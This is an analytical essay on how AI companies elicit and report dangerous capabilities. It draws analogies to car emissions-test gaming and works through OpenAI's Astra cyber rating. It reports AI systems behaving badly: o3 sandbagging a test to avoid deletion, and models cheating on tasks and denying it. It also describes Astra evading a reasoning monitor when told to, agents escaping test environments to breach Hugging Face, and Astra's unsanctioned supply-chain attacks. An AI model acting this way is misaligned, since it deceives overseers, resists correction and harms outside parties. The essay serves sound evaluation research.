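Developers also have reasons to test properly. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a company with a good reputation for safety to attract better staff and more customers, and to run less risk of a damaging incident. Their argument is about why companies do safety research, and it applies only partly to elicitation. Outsiders can easily see that a company ran an evaluation but can't easily see how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities, so a good reputation may depend more on publishing results than on getting them right.

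Liability could encourage or discourage thorough testing. If somebody used a model in an attack, a company that had tested it carelessly might struggle to defend itself in court. But a thorough test leaves a record that the company knew about the danger. The threat of lawsuits encourages good testing only if courts treat failing to look for a danger as seriously as releasing a model despite a known one.

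Customers and investors also take a "High" or "Critical" rating as a sign that a model is powerful. If a company already has the required safeguards, as Anthropic largely did when it released Claude Opus 4, a high rating does it little harm and may even help sales. Companies are probably most tempted to score low at the next threshold up, where the safeguards don't exist yet and finding that a model has reached the threshold could stop development. Even there, a company may still give the higher rating, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at Critical.

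### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

Carmakers have faced the same incentive for much longer. In Europe, a car's official CO2 figure came from a laboratory test in which a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. For about a decade, the figure mattered mainly for labels and advertising. Then the European Union announced a limit on each carmaker's average emissions in 2007, made it law in 2009 and phased it in by 2015. Several countries also began to tax cars by their official emissions. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it, and without any changes the average fine would have been €1,250 per car.

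Official emissions then fell about three times as fast as before. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries to see whether real emissions had fallen too. The last column below applies the study's average gap to the official figure.

| Year | Official CO2 (grams per km) | Gap between road and laboratory | Implied CO2 on the road |
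|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 8% | about 184 |
| 2017 | 119 | 39% | about 165 |

The official figure fell by 51 grams, but the implied road figure fell by only about 18, so nearly two thirds of the improvement did not occur on the road. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found almost the same share, around 65%, for the gains since the policy began.

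Reynaert and Sallee used fuel-card records of 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 Dutch drivers. The gap was around 12% for cars released in the late 1990s and changed little until the mid-2000s, then rose to almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could raise the gap in every year, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew. The gap also still grew after Reynaert and Sallee controlled for the car model, the season, the distance driven and the car's age.

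The rules applied to all carmakers at once, so there was no unregulated group to compare them with. The case for gaming therefore rests on the timing and on the weakness of other explanations. One alternative is that people with efficient cars drive more carelessly because fuel costs them less. If so, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which use less fuel, but it didn't.

Carmakers had many ways to lower their fuel use in the test. They paid the facilities that ran it, and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car. According to press and industry accounts, they removed side mirrors, roof racks and optional equipment, taped over seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to the exact speeds in the test. Each of these changes saves a little fuel, and none requires falsifying a reading. The gap grew for every major carmaker and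 was largest for Renault, Toyota and Ford.

Reynaert and Sallee's simulations also suggest why few people complained. Gaming misled buyers about fuel costs, but it saved carmakers money, which kept prices down. Buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from the bad information. Most of the harm fell on people outside the sale, through higher emissions. An AI company's customers are in a similar position, because they get a model sooner and with fewer restrictions when a test understates its danger.

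The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) compared its results with readings from fuel meters built into about 8 million cars in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*. They found a gap between official and real emissions of 18% for combustion cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The new test is clearly better than the old one, but the gap has started to grow again. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions fell by 28%, while estimated real emissions fell by 15%, nearly all of it due to electric cars.

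Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure in 2023, mainly because the test assumes that owners drive on battery power far more than they do. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports an average of 145 grams for cars registered in 2024, against an official 24, and adds that carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction due in 2027. This error can occur without anyone tampering with a car. An AI evaluation can understate a model's danger in the same way if it assumes that attackers will use the model for an hour, without tools, when they would use it for weeks.

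### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official US emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. It detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the total at about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016.

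Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software, because the cars passed every time. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesels, and the cars' road results did not match their laboratory results. Federal and Californian regulators then investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to installing the software in September 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

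The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but high emissions could have had an innocent cause, such as a faulty part. Only the investigation and the admission established intent. No similar investigation or admission established intent behind the European fuel gap, although it involved far more cars.

AI regulators have no equivalent of the road test, because they can't wait for attacks to happen before measuring how much a model helps attackers. They can watch how well the model does similar but legitimate work after release, or give it a second, low-stakes test, as researchers did in schools.

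### How testing choices change a score

An evaluator makes several choices that can each move a score by more than the distance to the cut-off.

The number of attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8*ᵏ*

If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, it will solve about 67% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 89% in ten. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest will also average 20% on a single attempt, but it will still score 20% after ten. A report should therefore give results for each task, or at least for several numbers of attempts.

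How many attempts an evaluation should count depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a computer can try ten programs and see which one works, so the best of ten is a fair measure. A novice who gets ten different laboratory protocols often can't tell which is right, so the score from a single attempt may better reflect what that person could achieve.

A model's budget is the time, computing or text it can use before the evaluator stops it. Suppose the cut-off is 50%, and a model scores 20% with a small budget, 29% with twice that budget and 38% with four times it. The score rises by 9 points with each doubling, so if that trend continued, the model would pass the cut-off after two more. An evaluator who reported only the 38% would be reporting the model's score when testing stopped, without showing that it could probably score higher with a larger budget.

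Further training matters mostly because models refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 50 questions and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. Its score is 48% if refusals count as wrong answers, but it got 80% of the questions it attempted right. An attacker who stole the weights could train the refusals away, so the evaluator should do the same before testing. An attacker using the public service would first have to get past the refusals, so a test of the whole product can fairly count them as wrong answers.

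How a test is marked also affects its score. In 2025, METR had an AI agent attempt real programming tasks, and the agent's code often passed all the automatic checks but very rarely passed human review (*Progress Report*, 2025). Either method could be right for some purpose. But a company that used automatic checks for its public benchmarks and strict human review for its dangerous capability tests would get high scores on the benchmarks and low scores on the tests for similar work.

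Recently the hardest choice has been how to treat cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. For example, a hypothetical model that solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 would score 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success.

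| How the evaluator treats cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| As success | 70% |
| As failure | 50% |
| Leaves those tasks out | 62.5% |

With a cut-off of 60%, the evaluator's rule on cheating decides the result. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly. The best solution is to fix the fault that allowed the cheating and rerun the affected tasks. In a cybersecurity evaluation, cheating may be evidence of the dangerous skill, since the model has found and used a flaw in a computer system.

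The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most denied it when the institute asked them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they grow.

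### Weak elicitation in published reports, and whether anyone intends it

Published reports rarely contain an obvious fault. More often they leave out the settings, giving a score such as 31% without the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit or the share of refusals. Sometimes a report does include the details that show the problem, as with the quizzes that OpenAI's contractors took while ChatGPT Agent's safeguards were on.

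A danger test score is probably too low if many attempts ran out of time, or if a new model does worse than its predecessor on danger tests but better on everything else. The most telling comparison is between the settings a company uses for its danger tests and those it uses for the results in its launch announcement. If the advertised coding score came from the company's best agent software and the cybersecurity score came from a simple text prompt, the company knew how to get better performance from the model but didn't do so on the cybersecurity test.

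Even that would not prove that the company wanted a low score. The people who run danger tests may have less time and computing power than the people who prepare a launch. Nearly every shortcut in elicitation lowers the score, because making less effort can't get a model to show more ability than it has. Hurried testers and dishonest ones therefore both produce scores that are too low, so the direction of the error is not evidence of intent.

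No AI company has publicly admitted to rigging its tests, as Volkswagen did. The public evidence consists of the incentive, the opportunity, and omissions such as the elicitation techniques missing from some of Anthropic's 2024 tests. Anthropic disclosed those omissions itself, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide them, but outsiders mostly learn about the omissions that companies choose to disclose. Proving intent would require internal records showing, for instance, that the company left out trial runs with higher scores or that someone weakened the settings after seeing a result.

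The European fuel gap suggests that a reviewer shouldn't wait for proof of bad faith. Carmakers' fuel figures drifted far from actual fuel use through many small choices that the rules allowed, and would have been just as wrong if every engineer had acted in good faith. A reviewer can estimate how much too low a score is, and correct for it, without accusing anyone.

### Models that recognise a test

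Carmakers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about AI tests. This ability, called evaluation awareness, becomes a problem for capability tests if the model also deliberately underperforms (sandbags). It might do this if training had given it goals that a high score would put at risk, for example because the developer would retrain it.

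*Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's briefing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models faced deletion. Although nobody had told it to preserve itself, the model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

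The experiment shows that a model can sandbag when it has a reason to, and that its written reasoning can reveal this. Because the researchers supplied the reason, the experiment doesn't show how often sandbagging happens in ordinary evaluations. Real test questions don't usually include a threat, though a model could have learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions.

Models certainly recognise many tests. O'Brien cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, published with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

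| | Predecessor | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model correctly identified | 72% | 80% |
| Interactions in which it disclosed that it thought it was in a test | 11% | 2.3% |

If the two rows cover similar tests, the older model mentioned being tested in at most about 15% of the tests it could recognise, and Opus 4.6 did so in about 3%. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor measure of its awareness, and it is becoming less reliable.

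The share of tests a model identifies, such as 80%, is hard to interpret without knowing how often it also mistakes real use for a test. A model that labelled everything a test would identify 100% of tests. If a model flags 80% of tests and 30% of real conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test, fewer than 3 in 1,000 of the conversations it flags are tests. If it underperformed whenever it suspected a test, it would also underperform in 30% of its real conversations, and customers would notice. Volkswagen's emissions software avoided this problem because its cues matched the official test so closely. To sandbag only on tests, a model would need cues about as good, and evaluators can remove some of those cues by making tests resemble ordinary work.

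American models were the first to show much evaluation awareness. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, a laboratory called Neo Research made the finding, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

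### What awareness does to behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to respond safely. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look good.

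Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and misleading it about the evaluation's purpose made them substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. So a model may fail a test because it misunderstood what the tester wants, without trying to deceive.

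A small experiment on a newer model seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that invited cheating. With one added sentence about testing, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

But the added sentence told the models that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour, so it revealed something about the test's purpose as well as that they were being tested. That fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, the newer model uses a hint about what testers are looking for much more than its predecessor did. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its own solutions, which at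 first made its cheating look like an error by the automatic marker.

Both studies show that a single sentence can change a result a great deal. Neither shows that models hide dangerous skills, because both measured conduct rather than ability. An evaluator can run the same capability test with different descriptions of its purpose to find out whether the score depends on the description.

### How evaluators look for sandbagging, and how well it works

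Most checks rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system search this text for signs of deliberate failure. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions whose answers might reveal that the results were misleading. From both, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to have underperformed deliberately.

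METR had some grounds for trusting the method. In a separate study, it gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect this from the text. A complicated plan to fail a test should likewise show up in the reasoning, but giving a wrong answer on purpose takes little planning and might not.

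Models can now also do much more without writing anything down. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, predicted that by 2028 leading models might complete, without written reasoning, tasks that take people more than 7 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tasks on GPT-6 Astra and estimated that the length at which it succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks. Even at the low end, the model could easily decide on a wrong answer without showing this in writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

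Developers can slow this down by not training models against what they write in their reasoning, which would teach them to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. OpenAI told METR that it avoids such training. Still, METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

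Other checks don't depend on reasoning. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right. It has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer, so a score that low suggests that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. This check catches only crude sandbagging, since a model could aim for a plausible score. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on correct answers to some of the questions. If its score on the remaining questions jumps, it probably had the ability already, because a little training wouldn't teach a difficult skill.

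Nobody knows how reliably these checks detect a model that is sandbagging, and the value of a clean result depends on that. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, and their check wrongly flags 5% of honest models. If the check catches 60% of sandbaggers, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.2%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls to 4.2%, which hardly justifies running the check. Researchers can train models to underperform and count how many the check catches, but a model that learned to sandbag by itself might underperform in a different way.

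### Telling inability, weak elicitation and sandbagging apart

No single result settles the matter, but the three explanations predict different patterns.

| What the evaluator does | The model lacks the ability | Elicitation was weak | The model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds attempts, time and better tools | Score soon levels off | Score keeps rising | Score may not move |
| Trains briefly on correct answers to some questions | Little change on the rest | Some improvement, for instance in format or refusals | Large jump on the rest |
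| Changes what the model can infer about the test and its stakes | No change | No change, unless the instructions were unclear | Score follows the apparent stakes |
| Looks at which tasks the model fails | Mostly the hardest | Those cut short by limits, refusals or broken tools | Easy ones too, or more than chance would produce |
| Tests the same skill in ordinary work | Equally poor | Better with better tools | Better even with the same tools |

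Suppose a model solves 18 of 60 cybersecurity tasks, and the cut-off is 30. The logs show that 14 of its 42 failures ended at the time limit and 5 more followed a tool crash. With more time and a repaired tool, it solves 27. The evaluators then switch to the agent software the company used for its advertised coding score, and the model solves 33, which is above the cut-off. The original score was below the cut-off because the elicitation was weak.

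Now suppose another model solves 18 tasks whatever tools it gets, but 34 when the evaluators present the same tasks as routine maintenance for a customer. It clearly can solve more than 18. On the original tasks, it may have refused without saying so, misunderstood what the evaluators wanted, or sandbagged. To tell which, the evaluators could remove its tendency to refuse, state the purpose plainly, and then vary only what they tell it about the consequences of a high score. If the score falls when the stated consequences are worse for the model, sandbagging is the best explanation.

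The committee can decide on release before it knows the cause. It should use the 34, because an attacker could also present the tasks as maintenance. The cause does affect what evaluators do next, because they can clarify an instruction in an afternoon, but if the model was sandbagging, they can no longer trust its low scores on other dangerous capability tests.

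## Tracing a result to the decision it was meant to trigger

An accurate score improves safety only if somebody acts on it. To find out whether a result changed anything, a reviewer can set out what the company promised in its policy, what it did and when, and what it would probably have done without the test.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the test, but some indirect evidence is usually available. A company can't have taken a step because of a result it didn't yet have. If a new rule covers every model, one model's score is less likely to be the reason for it. And if the company released a similar model with a lower rating, the difference in how it treated the two gives a rough idea of the rating's effect.

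OpenAI's Astra, which the company released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, is a good case for tracing a result to a decision. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

### What OpenAI had promised

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

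Either one requires OpenAI to halt development until it specifies suitable safeguards, and the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that these must reduce the risk enough during development as well as at release. These rules don't forbid OpenAI from releasing a Critical model. One commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, had taken the top level of the older scale to mean "do not train further". Another, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

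### From the first warning to the release

Before anyone rated Astra, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environments at least three times over three weeks, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). In one case, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its infrastructure.

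On 7 August OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected the model's weights more strongly and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), if staff could not establish within 30 minutes that the monitoring system's most serious alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a "significant number" of other workloads.

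OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

| What the framework requires | What OpenAI reports doing | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified safeguards at a Critical standard | Listed new controls on 7 August and paused the Astra work that fell short of them | Partial, because other Astra work continued |
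| Reduce the risk enough during development | Isolated and monitored Astra, encrypted its weights, and kept some work paused for weeks | Good, by OpenAI's own account |
| Reduce the risk enough before release | Trained the model to refuse more reliably, added monitoring and limited access to advanced cyber functions | Unclear, because the full safeguards report is confidential |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group advise and leadership decide | The group made a recommendation, and leadership found the safeguards sufficient | Yes |

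The halt is the hardest to judge. On 7 August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the duty to halt did not apply. By the time it made that finding, it had already specified the safeguards, so the duty no longer required a halt. The company seems to have followed its policy, but the policy requires much less than the word "halt" suggests.

### The tests behind the rating

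Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model's training data probably included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

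OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, the same check researchers have used on school tests and arithmetic benchmarks. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Question sets of this kind start from known flaws, whereas the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI's security experts therefore had Astra try to attack a browser and an operating system, with up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12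 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" group. According to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

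The first route to Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's expert trials covered two, and Irregular's results count somewhat against the claim that Astra meets this requirement. A company determined to avoid the rating could have argued that Astra was still only High. OpenAI didn't, which is some evidence that it was not biasing its judgement towards a lower rating in this case.

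Lower scores in the same system card deserve less trust. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly. Sandbagging can't produce a high score, so this casts no doubt on the cyber rating, but it weakens OpenAI's findings that Astra was below Critical for biology and below High for AI self-improvement. Nothing suggests, however, that Astra sandbagged on those tests without instructions.

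### What the rating probably changed

Several things were pushing OpenAI towards caution that summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a wave of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and US lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Crediting the Astra evaluation with everything OpenAI did in August would therefore exaggerate its effect.

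| Step | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI gives the breach as its reason |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools | Hugging Face breach | The rule covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | Evaluation of Astra | OpenAI added the rule after its finding of 7 August, for Astra alone |
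| Delay to the largest training run | Both | OpenAI cites both and doesn't separate their effects |
| Monitoring of customers' Astra agents for unauthorised actions | Probably the evaluation | OpenAI introduced it with Astra, its first Critical model |
| Strict limits on cyber help for ordinary users | Mostly earlier policy | GPT-5.6 Sol already had similar limits |

On 22 September OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card. It rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had already designed for GPT-5.6. Astra's extra protection therefore matched the difference in ratings. But Astra was also the most capable of the three, and OpenAI might have protected it better under any rating, so the comparison gives an upper estimate of the rating's effect on protection.

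The limits on ordinary users changed less than the news coverage implied. OpenAI measured how often each model completed several kinds of security task, both with normal safeguards and through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, normal access | Astra, normal access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an attack to show that a flaw is real | 5% | 2.4% | 92% |
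| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

So OpenAI was already withholding nearly all of this help from the public when its best model was rated only High. If it had rated Astra High, ordinary users would probably have got much the same product.

Astra's resistance to misuse improved more. In a set of prompts written to trick models into giving cyber help, it refused 91.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI built the test, since it designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. An 8.5% failure rate also isn't small for a determined attacker. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

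1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's separate filters and avoid having the account closed. Four outside companies attacked the whole system before release, and none found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, which it says it addressed.

### Later checks by the UK's AI Security Institute

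On 1 December, the institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones, and AISI had deliberately left no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

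If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI used only one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders. A real company's staff might have noticed an attack that lasted five hours.

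Even so, the result supports OpenAI's rating, particularly on the second route to Critical. The network was fairly secure and had no planted way in, so the models had to work out their own path through it, which is close to devising a new attack from a high-level goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

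AISI's test doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to release the model, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI relied on to justify the release. A test of the public version by equally skilled attackers would give much more direct evidence about that decision.

An earlier AISI finding concerns a different part of OpenAI's case, the claim that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. When OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets near very hard cybersecurity tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But on 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's simulated setting evidently did not carry over to AISI's. OpenAI had added monitoring in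 case its alignment training failed, and AISI's finding makes that monitoring more important.

### Two readings of the same month

On the favourable reading, the evaluation worked as intended. OpenAI found a dangerous capability before release, told the public within a day, tightened its controls and waited until they were in place. This reading explains why it imposed some rules on Astra alone and went public while its evidence was still preliminary. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, said he was proud that it was "erring on the side of caution".

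On the sceptical reading, OpenAI set the test, marked it, judged its own safeguards and released the model within a month. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) notes that the model shipped two days after the rating, "minus the part that had earned it". Fadilpašić's article *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) ran under a headline saying the company "releases it anyway". This reading explains the short gap between rating and release, and why ordinary users faced much the same limits as before. It does less to explain why OpenAI chose the higher rating, which brought extra duties during development, when the evidence also allowed the lower one.

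The evaluation probably changed how OpenAI developed Astra but not its decision to release it. It almost certainly led to closer monitoring and tighter security around the model. It probably also slowed some work, since OpenAI says it delayed parts of both development and release. There is little evidence that the rating ever put the release in doubt.

Some facts that OpenAI could disclose would settle more of this:

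- **The release date it was planning before 7 August.** If it had always intended to launch in early September, the rating cost it little or no time. If it had planned to launch in mid-August, the rating probably caused a delay of about three weeks, though the breach may account for some of that.
- **What would have blocked the release.** A limit on successful jailbreaks, written down before the testing began, would show that the safeguards could have failed the review. If the committee decided what was sufficient after seeing the results, the review was a much weaker constraint.
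- **What the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and when.** An early recommendation to wait, which leadership then followed, would be strong evidence for the favourable reading.
- **Which work it paused.** Stopping the runs that would produce the next model is expensive. Stopping small experiments that staff could easily postpone is not.

An outside reviewer could verify all four from internal records without publishing anything useful to an attacker.

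### Side effects

The restrictions affected defenders as well as attackers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged they would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and vetted users of Daybreak Blue were to get access later. Defenders outside the programme could find that Astra almost never helped them confirm whether a flaw was exploitable, while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt customers whose work was unrelated to security.

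These drawbacks are a reason to criticize the choice of safeguards, but not the evaluation, unless it overestimated what Astra could do. AISI's later results make an overestimate unlikely.

Some side effects of Astra's tests were good. The tests uncovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI and Irregular began reporting these flaws to the software's maintainers. Each fix makes users safer whether or not OpenAI's rating was correct.

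The rating was also good publicity, since customers and investors could take it as a sign of a powerful model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave Axios the story first. Four weeks later, OpenAI launched Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the rating for publicity, and the delays and extra computing were real expenses. But a reviewer can't treat a high rating as an admission against the company's interest, especially when the company can announce the rating and release the model in the same week.

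The worst side effect came from testing itself, when agents taking a dangerous capability evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Their safeguards had been deliberately lowered so that they would show what they could do. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access. Good elicitation makes such accidents more likely, because it means giving a capable model tools, time and few restrictions. A company deciding whether a test is worth running should therefore count the harm it could do to outsiders, along with the staff and computing it needs.

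## Checking whether the threshold changes as models approach it

A company that has promised to act when a model reaches a threshold can avoid acting by getting a low score or by moving the threshold. Companies publish their policies, so moving the threshold leaves a public record, but a reviewer who reads only the current version will miss the change.

The reviewer should collect every dated version of the company's policy and compare the definition of the threshold, the evidence that would show a model had reached it, and the action the company promised. Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, a company might keep its definition of a dangerous model but require stronger evidence before calling any model dangerous, or keep both the definition and the evidence requirement but promise to do less.

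### Pass marks under the No Child Left Behind Act

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 gave American states until 2014 to make all their pupils "proficient". But each state wrote its own tests and decided what counted as proficient (NCES, *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, 2011). A state with too many failing pupils could teach them better or lower its pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve and half the pupils pass, lowering the pass mark by a quarter of a standard deviation raises the pass rate to about 60% without any change in scores.

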